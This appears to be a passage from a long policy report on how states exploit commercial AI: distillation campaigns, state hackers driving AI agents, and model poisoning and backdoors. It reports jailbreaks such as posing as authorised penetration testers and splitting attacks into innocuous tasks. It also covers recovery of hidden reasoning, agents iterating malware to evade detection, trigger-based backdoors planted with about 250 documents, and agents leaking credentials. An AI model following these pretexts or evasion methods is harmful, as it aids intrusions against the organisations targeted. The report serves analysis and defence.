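Anthropic attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in MiniMax's case, a match with the company's public release plans. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports the chip export restrictions that it says its findings justify. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, presents the figures as Anthropic's own claims. But other companies have described similar conduct. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers, and Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according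 to the national security publication Lawfare. It is therefore hard to doubt that large-scale copying took place, although the exact figures rely on Anthropic's logs.

The advisory also has weaknesses. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of them. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later that year, which may explain some of the mismatch, but the agencies do not distinguish between versions. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model OpenAI lets anyone download. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot had told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

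### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This claim appears in the summary and, in similar words, in the section on attribution. Neither passage gives any evidence for it, such as an order, a payment or a report to a ministry.

The documents that Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators about the collection of American models' answers, so some Chinese officials knew of the allegation two months before the advisory. Neither fact shows that officials knew about the fake accounts while the companies were setting them up, or that the government approved of using stolen credit cards.

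Anthropic's findings make it seem less likely that the Chinese government directed these campaigns. The requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude included surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Anthropic thinks the user probably belonged to or worked with the Chinese armed forces and believed that the footage was going to Kimi. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers who were building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. A government that controlled these campaigns would be unlikely to let its companies send such material to an American competitor. It seems more likely that the companies were cutting corners and that the government knew of the practice only in general terms, if at all.

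China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation on 9 September as "groundless in fact and without basis in law", in the English version in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide. It accused Washington of double standards, since American companies had themselves reported distilling Chinese models, and of using its security agencies to protect private commercial interests. It also objected to the geographical limits in American user agreements as unfair, and promised countermeasures if the United States suppressed Chinese companies on the pretext of distillation. The full translation in The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) contains no answer to the charges about false identities and evasion of access controls.

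### Hacking, breach of contract or competition

The ministry is right about distillation, which is legal. If it were the only complaint, the dispute would be about competition. The charge of double standards is weaker, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for others to build on, and an American company can distil one within its licence terms without deceiving anyone.

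A company that uses Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms breaches its contract, and the usual remedies are closing its account or suing it. Using stolen payment cards or other customers' access keys is fraud, whatever the buyer does with the answers. Bypassing a technical control is the closest to hacking. For example, Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning from users, and it reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover it.

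It is unclear whether this copying breaks American law. Just Security suggests that the federal statute against unauthorised access to computers may fit better than trade secret law, because the distillers used fraudulent credentials to get round restrictions. No court has settled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and that claim is hard to make about text that the company sends to any paying customer. Some cases fit neither law. SenseTime, another company in Anthropic's report, bought transcripts from data vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, so it needed no account of its own.

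Critics have also accused the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on online material, often without the owners' permission. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that American courts can already hold AI companies responsible for infringing copyright. It adds that the government has its own interest in keeping copied abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, regardless of what the companies did. That interest is a good reason for the government to get involved, but it does not excuse the companies' conduct.

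On the public evidence, most of this copying is fraud and breach of contract by companies looking for a commercial advantage. It has little in common with the break-ins that the agencies attribute to Volt Typhoon.

### Whether copied abilities help an army

A state can benefit from copying that it did not order. US agencies warned that advances in Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities for use against the United States and its allies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. Anthropic says the copied abilities come without the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or intrusions.

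The training objective makes this plausible. A distiller who asks about code and mathematics receives very few refusals, so the student model sees almost no examples of when to refuse. It also lacks the filters that screen requests to Claude, which remain on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic reports that its own research found a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It did not publish the test results, so others cannot yet judge how large the effect is.

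Safeguards on a model can still limit what others copy from it. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Z.AI tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, but according to Anthropic, Fable's stronger safeguards degraded the results so much that Z.AI gave up. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. A safeguard on one model therefore helps less when a distiller can switch to another with similar abilities.

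The missing safeguards matter less for an army, because a state that trains its own model decides what the model should refuse. DeepSeek used Claude to write answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. Missing safeguards matter more when a company publishes the weights of a distilled model, because criminals and governments without an AI industry can then use it too.

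Copying mainly saves an army time. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, and distillation may be part of the reason the gap is not longer. Just Security also cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, which found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. These contracts are good evidence that commercial models reach the Chinese armed forces, but they don't show how much of the models' ability came from Claude or GPT, or whether it made any difference in the field.

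### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

The agencies recommend that providers look for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. But an honest company's automated software may also run all night. Suppose a provider has one million honest accounts and 5,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 4,500 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones.

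The harm to those customers depends on what the provider does next. An identity check takes some time and means giving up some privacy, but an honest customer can usually pass it. The agencies also suggest covert measures. According to Help Net Security's summary, a provider can, without notice, limit how deeply the model reasons for a suspect or send the suspect's questions to a weaker model. Once it has confirmed malicious distillation, it can also secretly alter answers. A hospital programmer whose account the provider has wrongly flagged might spend days looking for the cause of the poorer answers. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, because a secretly weakened model would spoil their tests, but ordinary customers would get no warning.

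Other measures affect all users. Providers can add controlled noise to all answers, which makes copying harder but lowers accuracy. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version. The summary is less useful for training a student model, but also for a customer trying to find the step where an answer went wrong. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its programming interface from changing the messages that precede Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. This blocks a common trick for exposing the reasoning, but may also hinder developers who edit a conversation to correct an error.

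Account bans alone achieve little. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Bessent has threatened sanctions. Just Security recommends that the government begin with export restrictions on the companies involved, though it acknowledges that China could retaliate by limiting critical mineral exports.

By late November the combined pressure appeared to be slowing Chinese model releases. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributed delays in releasing models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic and to new American limits on the use of overseas data centres. The two causes are hard to separate, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told VOA that measures against distillation would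 probably have the earlier effect, because they disrupt the later training that companies use to improve existing models between major releases. He expected the limits on computing power to have a major impact on pretraining, and therefore on the next generation of models.

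## State hackers who use commercial AI as a tool

A state can gain from an American model without copying it, by having its hackers use the model against someone else through their own accounts or stolen ones. Several operations that came to light in 2025 and 2026 show how well the developer's refusals, monitoring and account bans work against these hackers.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it publicly tied to the Chinese state that November. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

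Claude Code is an agent, so it can pursue a goal through many steps by running a program, reading the result and deciding what to run next. The hackers built software around it to apply this loop to break-ins. Claude scanned a target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. According to HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points per target.

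Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", as quoted by Fox Business. That description is generous, since four to six human decisions for each of 30 targets add up to 120 to 180. Claude's share of the work also depends on how one measures it. Claude often made several requests a second, so if each request counts as a unit of work, software will do nearly all the work even when a person makes every important decision.

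Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to break into other people's networks. The hackers got round this by telling Claude that it worked for a security company testing a client's defences, and by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked like ordinary security work. Genuine testers make the same requests every day, and a model that refused them all would be useless for defence. Only the whole sequence of tasks showed that this was an attack, and Anthropic found it by watching how the accounts behaved.

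According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*, published in The Independent, Anthropic said that the hackers "succeeded in a small number of cases". It did not name the victims. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) notes that Claude sometimes invented passwords. Trying an invented password wastes a hacker's time and may set off an alarm, so somebody has to check what the model reports.

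Hamza Chaudhry asked how Anthropic had identified the attacker, how it had become aware of the attack, and which agencies and companies the hackers had targeted. Without the victims' names, outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's account with what happened on the victims' networks. The Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation". A year later, other security companies described similar operations after examining attackers' servers, so there is now little reason to doubt that hackers can work this way. The claim that China was responsible for GTG-1002 still depends on Anthropic's account.

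### Russian hackers and Ukrainian drone makers

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines "uplift" as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Its investigators judge uplift rather than measure it, because nobody can observe the same hackers carrying out the same operation without Claude. Anthropic also distinguishes uplift from autonomy. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

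One group in the report, GTG-20006, had methods and targets that match public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. At least one of its operators spoke Russian. The group scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and tried to take over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior officials. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels. It could then send malware to the guests, and it used the hotels' records to identify officials and drone manufacturers connected with Ukraine.

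The clearest military gain came from the drone industry. The hackers copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days taking the kit apart and obtained the system's design, its parts list, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. Russian engineers could use this material to look for ways to blind or mislead the drone, and the list of suppliers would show which factories its production depends on.

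GTG-20006 used Claude at every stage, from finding targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its most unusual use of Claude was to keep its malware working. Security products detect malware largely by features they have encountered before. Once a product can detect a tool, hackers normally have to write a new version, which takes skilled labour. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its tools and, if so, change and rebuild the tools until they went undetected, while the human operators mainly adjusted the instructions.

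Bahrami and colleagues had predicted that AI would repair broken access in this way and so ease the trade-off between speed, intensity and control. The case supports part of that prediction. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders write them. Because the operation was espionage, it does not show that AI can make an attack succeed at a time a commander chooses.

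AI also makes attribution harder, because an operation's skill is no longer a sign that a state is responsible. Anthropic traced another espionage operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. The group targeted about fifty organisations. Within a month, one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment. Investigators would once have attributed such a result to a well-funded agency.

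### Missile software in Yemen

A cell of Claude users in northern Yemen wanted to build weapons rather than break into networks. They were working on a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The ballistic missile was meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, far enough to reach Israel. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen, but the cell's location alone does not show whom it worked for.

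A guided weapon needs software that estimates its position, compares it with the planned path and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference. The cell used Claude Code in place of the engineers who would normally write that software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The cell eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence of a working weapon. Software is only one part of a missile, and the people in these cases already had hardware and some expertise, so Claude mainly made up for a shortage of programmers. That shortage may be serious for an armed group under embargo.

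Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had used Claude to help build a simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software.

A Chinese case in the same report shows another way to prepare for a ban. The user connected software written with Claude to a second AI model on an internal network, which Anthropic could not switch off. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the armed forces' Academy of Military Sciences. The user had Claude write about 16 software modules for jamming radars and choosing which air defences to attack first. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases.

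### Artex and the breaches of US agencies

American officials connect a program called Artex with the breaches of late 2026. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as a harness, meaning software that lets a language model run commands. Artex has no AI model of its own, so whoever runs it chooses one. It also keeps a shared record of what the model discovers and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents.

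The FBI's notice of 13 November lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that Artex can use. In the attackers' copies of Artex that investigators analysed, Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), said this was because the models are capable enough, cost little, and showed no visible guardrails when the user presented the work as authorised security testing. GTG-1002 had needed much the same pretext to get past Claude's guardrails.

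Vapor Panda, a group that the American security company CrowdStrike links to China, ran the best documented state-linked campaign with Artex. From 17 October, a single copy of Artex attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries on several continents and American defence and semiconductor companies. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), Artex ran mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person still picked the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

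CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a human hacker typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500. The number of successful break-ins is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had gone on to work inside the networks of nine organisations, but it told reporters that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger number includes cases in which the company had only moderate confidence. Nine successes would be about 4 per cent of the targets, and 140 would be about 70 per cent.

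Some of the success came from older thefts. The operator gave the agent a file stolen in 2022 from a Greek government body's mail server. The agent used the keys in it, which had probably never been changed, to read mailboxes. Stolen files that nobody had time to study can become useful when software can read them all.

In late November, Volz, Pager and Barnes reported in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had found an intrusion into a system for analysing open-source intelligence (public and commercially available material). WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) added a third agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Officials said that the hackers had not reached classified systems. An unclassified system can still hold sensitive material, because commercial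 data can reveal a great deal about people once analysts combine it. Hackers also appeared to have entered the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database police forces use to share records of fugitives, missing persons and criminal histories.

*The New York Times* linked these breaches to Artex and to suspected Chinese hackers on 4 December, but much remains unconfirmed. Two of CNN's sources saw no apparent connection between the CIA intrusion and the FBI database hack, according to WPXI, so a single Chinese campaign may not explain both. IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach* noted that the first accounts of the CIA breach did not establish whether the intruders had viewed, copied or removed anything. Republic World reported that it was also unclear whether the hackers had chosen these agencies or had come upon them while probing many networks at once. The officials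 quoted did not say which model powered Artex.

CISA and the FBI declined to comment on the newspaper's report, but CISA had issued an alert about such tools on 30 November. CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", its term for Artex and similar programs, at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* noted that CISA gave no number and named no agency. In CISA's view, the frameworks use the same techniques and attack the same weaknesses as human hackers, but let hackers reach more organisations, faster and by more routes.

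The Chinese embassy said that China consistently opposes hacking and cracks down on it under Chinese law. The Straits Times reported that the embassy accused others of spreading disinformation and using cybersecurity to smear China, and called for new international rules. Artex's developer denies responsibility for what others did with the program.

### What closing an account achieves

Monitoring gives a company a view of an operation that nobody else has. Anthropic could watch GTG-20006 improve its tools and the Yemeni cell investigate its failed test, and it warned others. It then closed the accounts, which forced the users to find another model or do the work themselves. Anthropic says it found no hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the period its report covers, and it credits their stronger safeguards.

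A banned user can come back with someone else's key, the code that lets a customer's software use the model and tells the AI company which customer to bill. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon found a campaign in which hackers used stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. When a company blocks a stolen key, it also cuts off the key's rightful owner, and the hackers can switch to another key.

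The most detailed evidence of how a hacker chooses between models comes from Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks. It studied a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai who attacked more than 460 targets in 2026. Nothing published shows that he worked for a state. He had set up access to Claude, OpenAI's Codex and several Chinese models, but he used DeepSeek for the autonomous attacks, running it through Hermes, an open-source agent framework with no safety restrictions of its own. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was his before Unit 42 contacted it.

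Unit 42 concludes that the American companies' controls probably pushed him towards DeepSeek. The evidence is suggestive but limited. His records for Claude Code contain ten entries, mostly connection tests, and Unit 42 recovered no logs of his conversations with Codex. He may also have preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap.

In one session, DeepSeek found a vulnerable program, saw that the owner's settings blocked the attack, and looked for a better target on its own. It chose a program with more than 600,000 installations, sampled about 100 of them and found three running vulnerable versions. It got into none of them because all the forms it could have used required a login. The hacker had more success by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 machines. When he asked his agent for a file server, it exposed him by sharing his entire home directory with the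 internet, including his keys, target lists and session logs.

A criminal who stole customer data from South Korean banks that autumn used different AI models for different tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that he ran Artex mainly on DeepSeek and asked Claude to help him find online groups where he could sell the data. If Anthropic had closed his account, he would have lost some help selling the data but could have kept breaking into banks.

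Artex has no user accounts that its developer could close. The developer removed the original code from the internet on 8 October, but other people had already copied it, adapted it and begun selling a commercial version. Artex is driven by a separate AI model. The Zhuhai hacker used DeepSeek through that company's own service, so DeepSeek could have seen his requests and cut him off, as OpenAI did. A Chinese company is unlikely to do this to hackers who work for its own government. And because DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, a state can run them on its own computers, where no company sees the requests. Vapor Panda may have done so to save money, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

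A ban therefore denies a state only the closed model's lead over the best open one, which is a matter of months by Just Security's estimate of how far Chinese models trail. For campaigns like Vapor Panda's, which use familiar techniques against neglected systems, an older model is good enough, so a ban achieves little. A ban should matter more when hackers search for undiscovered flaws, since a better model may find some that an older one misses. Bans and safeguards are therefore most worthwhile on a company's newest models, and only until someone publishes an equally capable one.

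### Repairing the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from its GTG-1002 investigation. In its cyber strategy, the FBI promises AI tools that speed up malware analysis and help decide which victims to warn first, according to CyberScoop, a computer security news site. A router manufacturer can also use a model to find the same flaws a hacker could find with it, then repair them for every customer.

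However, the manufacturer's patch protects only those who install it, and installing it can be disruptive. In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that a series of outages, including a nationwide halt to flights, came from maintenance and technical changes and not from a coordinated attack. He said institutions were taking systems offline to patch vulnerabilities and upgrade old technology. Officials have also warned that rushing to patch flaws found by AI could cause more outages. Any delay in patching helps hackers who use Artex, which works largely by flooding targets with attempts to exploit flaws that already have a patch.

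For now these tools generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect. Vapor Panda's agents sent far more commands than a careful spy would, and Meyers says organisations with good round-the-clock monitoring can still detect such attacks. This fits Maschmeyer's argument that hackers who gain speed and reach tend to lose control. Ireland's cybersecurity agency recommends decoy systems, which a fast and indiscriminate agent is likely to touch.

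Detection helps only if someone acts on it in time. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive within seconds, but the decision to take a working system offline may take an hour. CISA advises organisations to name in advance who may make that decision. Software could decide faster, but a false alarm would then shut down a hospital's records or a payment system without anyone's approval.

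Roth would rather give the agents less to find. Skilled hackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so an obscure organisation with an old, forgotten website was fairly safe. Agents make it practical to examine that website too. He wants organisations to justify every connection, account and feature they expose to the internet, and to withdraw some services altogether.

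## Tampering with models that companies and armed forces rely on

A state can also leave a rival's model in place and make it fail when the state chooses. The public evidence for such sabotage comes from experiments. In Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), Scott Pleasants, a US Army Reserve captain, argues that the danger is urgent, but he names no confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor in a model that people were using. He relies on laboratory research and Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a poisoned model's mistakes can look like ordinary defects.

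### How an attacker can change a model

Training data is the easiest target for an attacker to reach, because AI companies collect much of it from public web pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. Later in training, companies use much smaller sets of examples, which outside contractors often supply. If a spy among those contractors added poisoned examples, there would be fewer honest ones to counteract them.

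Poisoning works because a model learns whatever patterns its training data contains. If the same odd behaviour always follows a rare phrase, the model learns to connect the two. Its ordinary behaviour hardly changes, because the phrase appears nowhere else.

Most organisations buy or download a model and add software from other suppliers, so an attacker who corrupts one supplier can reach many customers. Pleasants points out that a backdoor in a widely shared model passes into every product built on it. An attacker can also get in through a contractor's access. In October 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code agent to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), the agent ran there for about two months,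 could write and install software, and appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture said the allegations were without merit, and there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the connection. If the report is right, someone who took over the agent could have changed the software on the system.

An attacker who can change a model's weights can train the finished model a little further on chosen examples and replace the original file with the altered one. This takes far less computing power than building a model. Many protections against theft, such as giving fewer people access, also help against tampering. Limiting outgoing data does not, because the attacker doesn't need to copy a large file out.

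### How few documents a simple backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that to tamper with a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute needed 250 documents for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas 0.1 per cent of the data would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

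Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor was harmless because its only effect was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger phrase.

To measure the effect, they used perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is to predict. It averages L, the number that distillation training makes as small as possible, over the T tokens of a text:

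$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{L}{T}\right)$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in 20, its perplexity on that text is 20. Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

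The same pattern held for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the backdoor worked.

This doesn't show that complex sabotage is as easy. To write gibberish, a model only has to connect a phrase with noise. To sabotage a power company's software, it would have to recognise the right situation and produce code that looked sound but failed in a way that helped the attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such behaviour takes more documents, or whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. They did find that further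 training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. They put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a company's filters. Their largest model was also small by current standards, with less than a fiftieth of DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that a model's size will protect it.

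### Why backdoors are hard to find

The best-known evidence that safety training can miss a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then applied the usual methods for removing bad behaviour. The backdoors could survive all of these methods, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). One method was adversarial training, in which developers provoke a model into misbehaving and train it not to. In some cases this taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

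Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors themselves after the models' initial training, so their paper shows how persistent a backdoor can be but doesn't test how easily an outsider could plant one. Later research has added detail but hasn't settled how persistent backdoors are. According to Souly and colleagues, one study of models with up to 7 billion parameters suggested that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, if planted in the first stage of training, also survives the later stages.

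Developers can filter the data before training or search the finished model for suspicious behaviour. Filtering can miss an attack because a model can learn a secret response that never appears in its training data, as Bouaziz and colleagues showed in 2025. Searching is hard because a tester who guesses almost the right trigger phrase may still see nothing wrong. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the real trigger, their models nearly always behaved normally.

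Defenders have one advantage. The attacker has to choose the poisoned material first, and the defender can then study both the data and the model for as long as necessary.

### Political words and insecure code from DeepSeek

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a model already in wide use, for behaviour that resembles a backdoor. The company's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

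The researchers prepared 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 settings that had nothing to do with the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model. They ran R1's weights themselves so that filters in DeepSeek's service could not affect the result. Another AI model rated the security of the code. A person rated 85 of the answers as a check, and the AI judge was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

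When nothing was added to the instructions, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent of the original rate, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 per cent.

Each setting produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 vulnerable answers. If the 19 per cent also comes from 250 answers, it is about 48. Chance could easily produce one or two gaps of 20 answers among 120 comparisons, so the Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. The broader finding is stronger, because CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several terms, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. However, CrowdStrike listed the settings without publishing the result for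 each, so readers cannot compare the Tibetan control system with one elsewhere.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined. This behaviour must come from the weights, since CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have led the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Lawfare treats the explanation as speculation, and CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause. Alternatively, R1 may have learned from web pages where those names appeared alongside poor code.

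An accident seems more likely than sabotage. A saboteur would want a larger effect and would be unlikely to choose trigger words that an American security company would try first. The flaws are equally dangerous for a customer in Tibet either way, and anyone who knew about the pattern could look for them. The effect may also spread through distillation, since a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed an even stronger bias.

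### What armed forces use commercial models for

More is publicly known about the United States than about other countries. The US military began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, to help choose targets. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted messages in one display. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders could use Maven with Claude to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, the Pentagon reportedly also used AI to help assess whether a strike would be legal.

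Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude. It reports that other parts of Maven found and recommended the targets, while Claude served as an interface that helped those parts work together. If Claude only presented the results, a saboteur who altered it could hide or distort an entry, but would do more damage by altering the model that recognises objects in pictures.

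Defense Department policy requires people to select all targets, but they had to work quickly. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence had not updated its records. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played any part. But the case shows that wrong information in a database can lead to a strike, so a saboteur might cause one without tampering with a model.

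By then the Pentagon had decided to stop using Claude. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* traces that label to the contract dispute rather than to tampering. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their technology on its classified networks, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026).

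The Pentagon took longer to stop using Claude than officials suggested. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran in late September (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). On 5 October the department said it had stopped.

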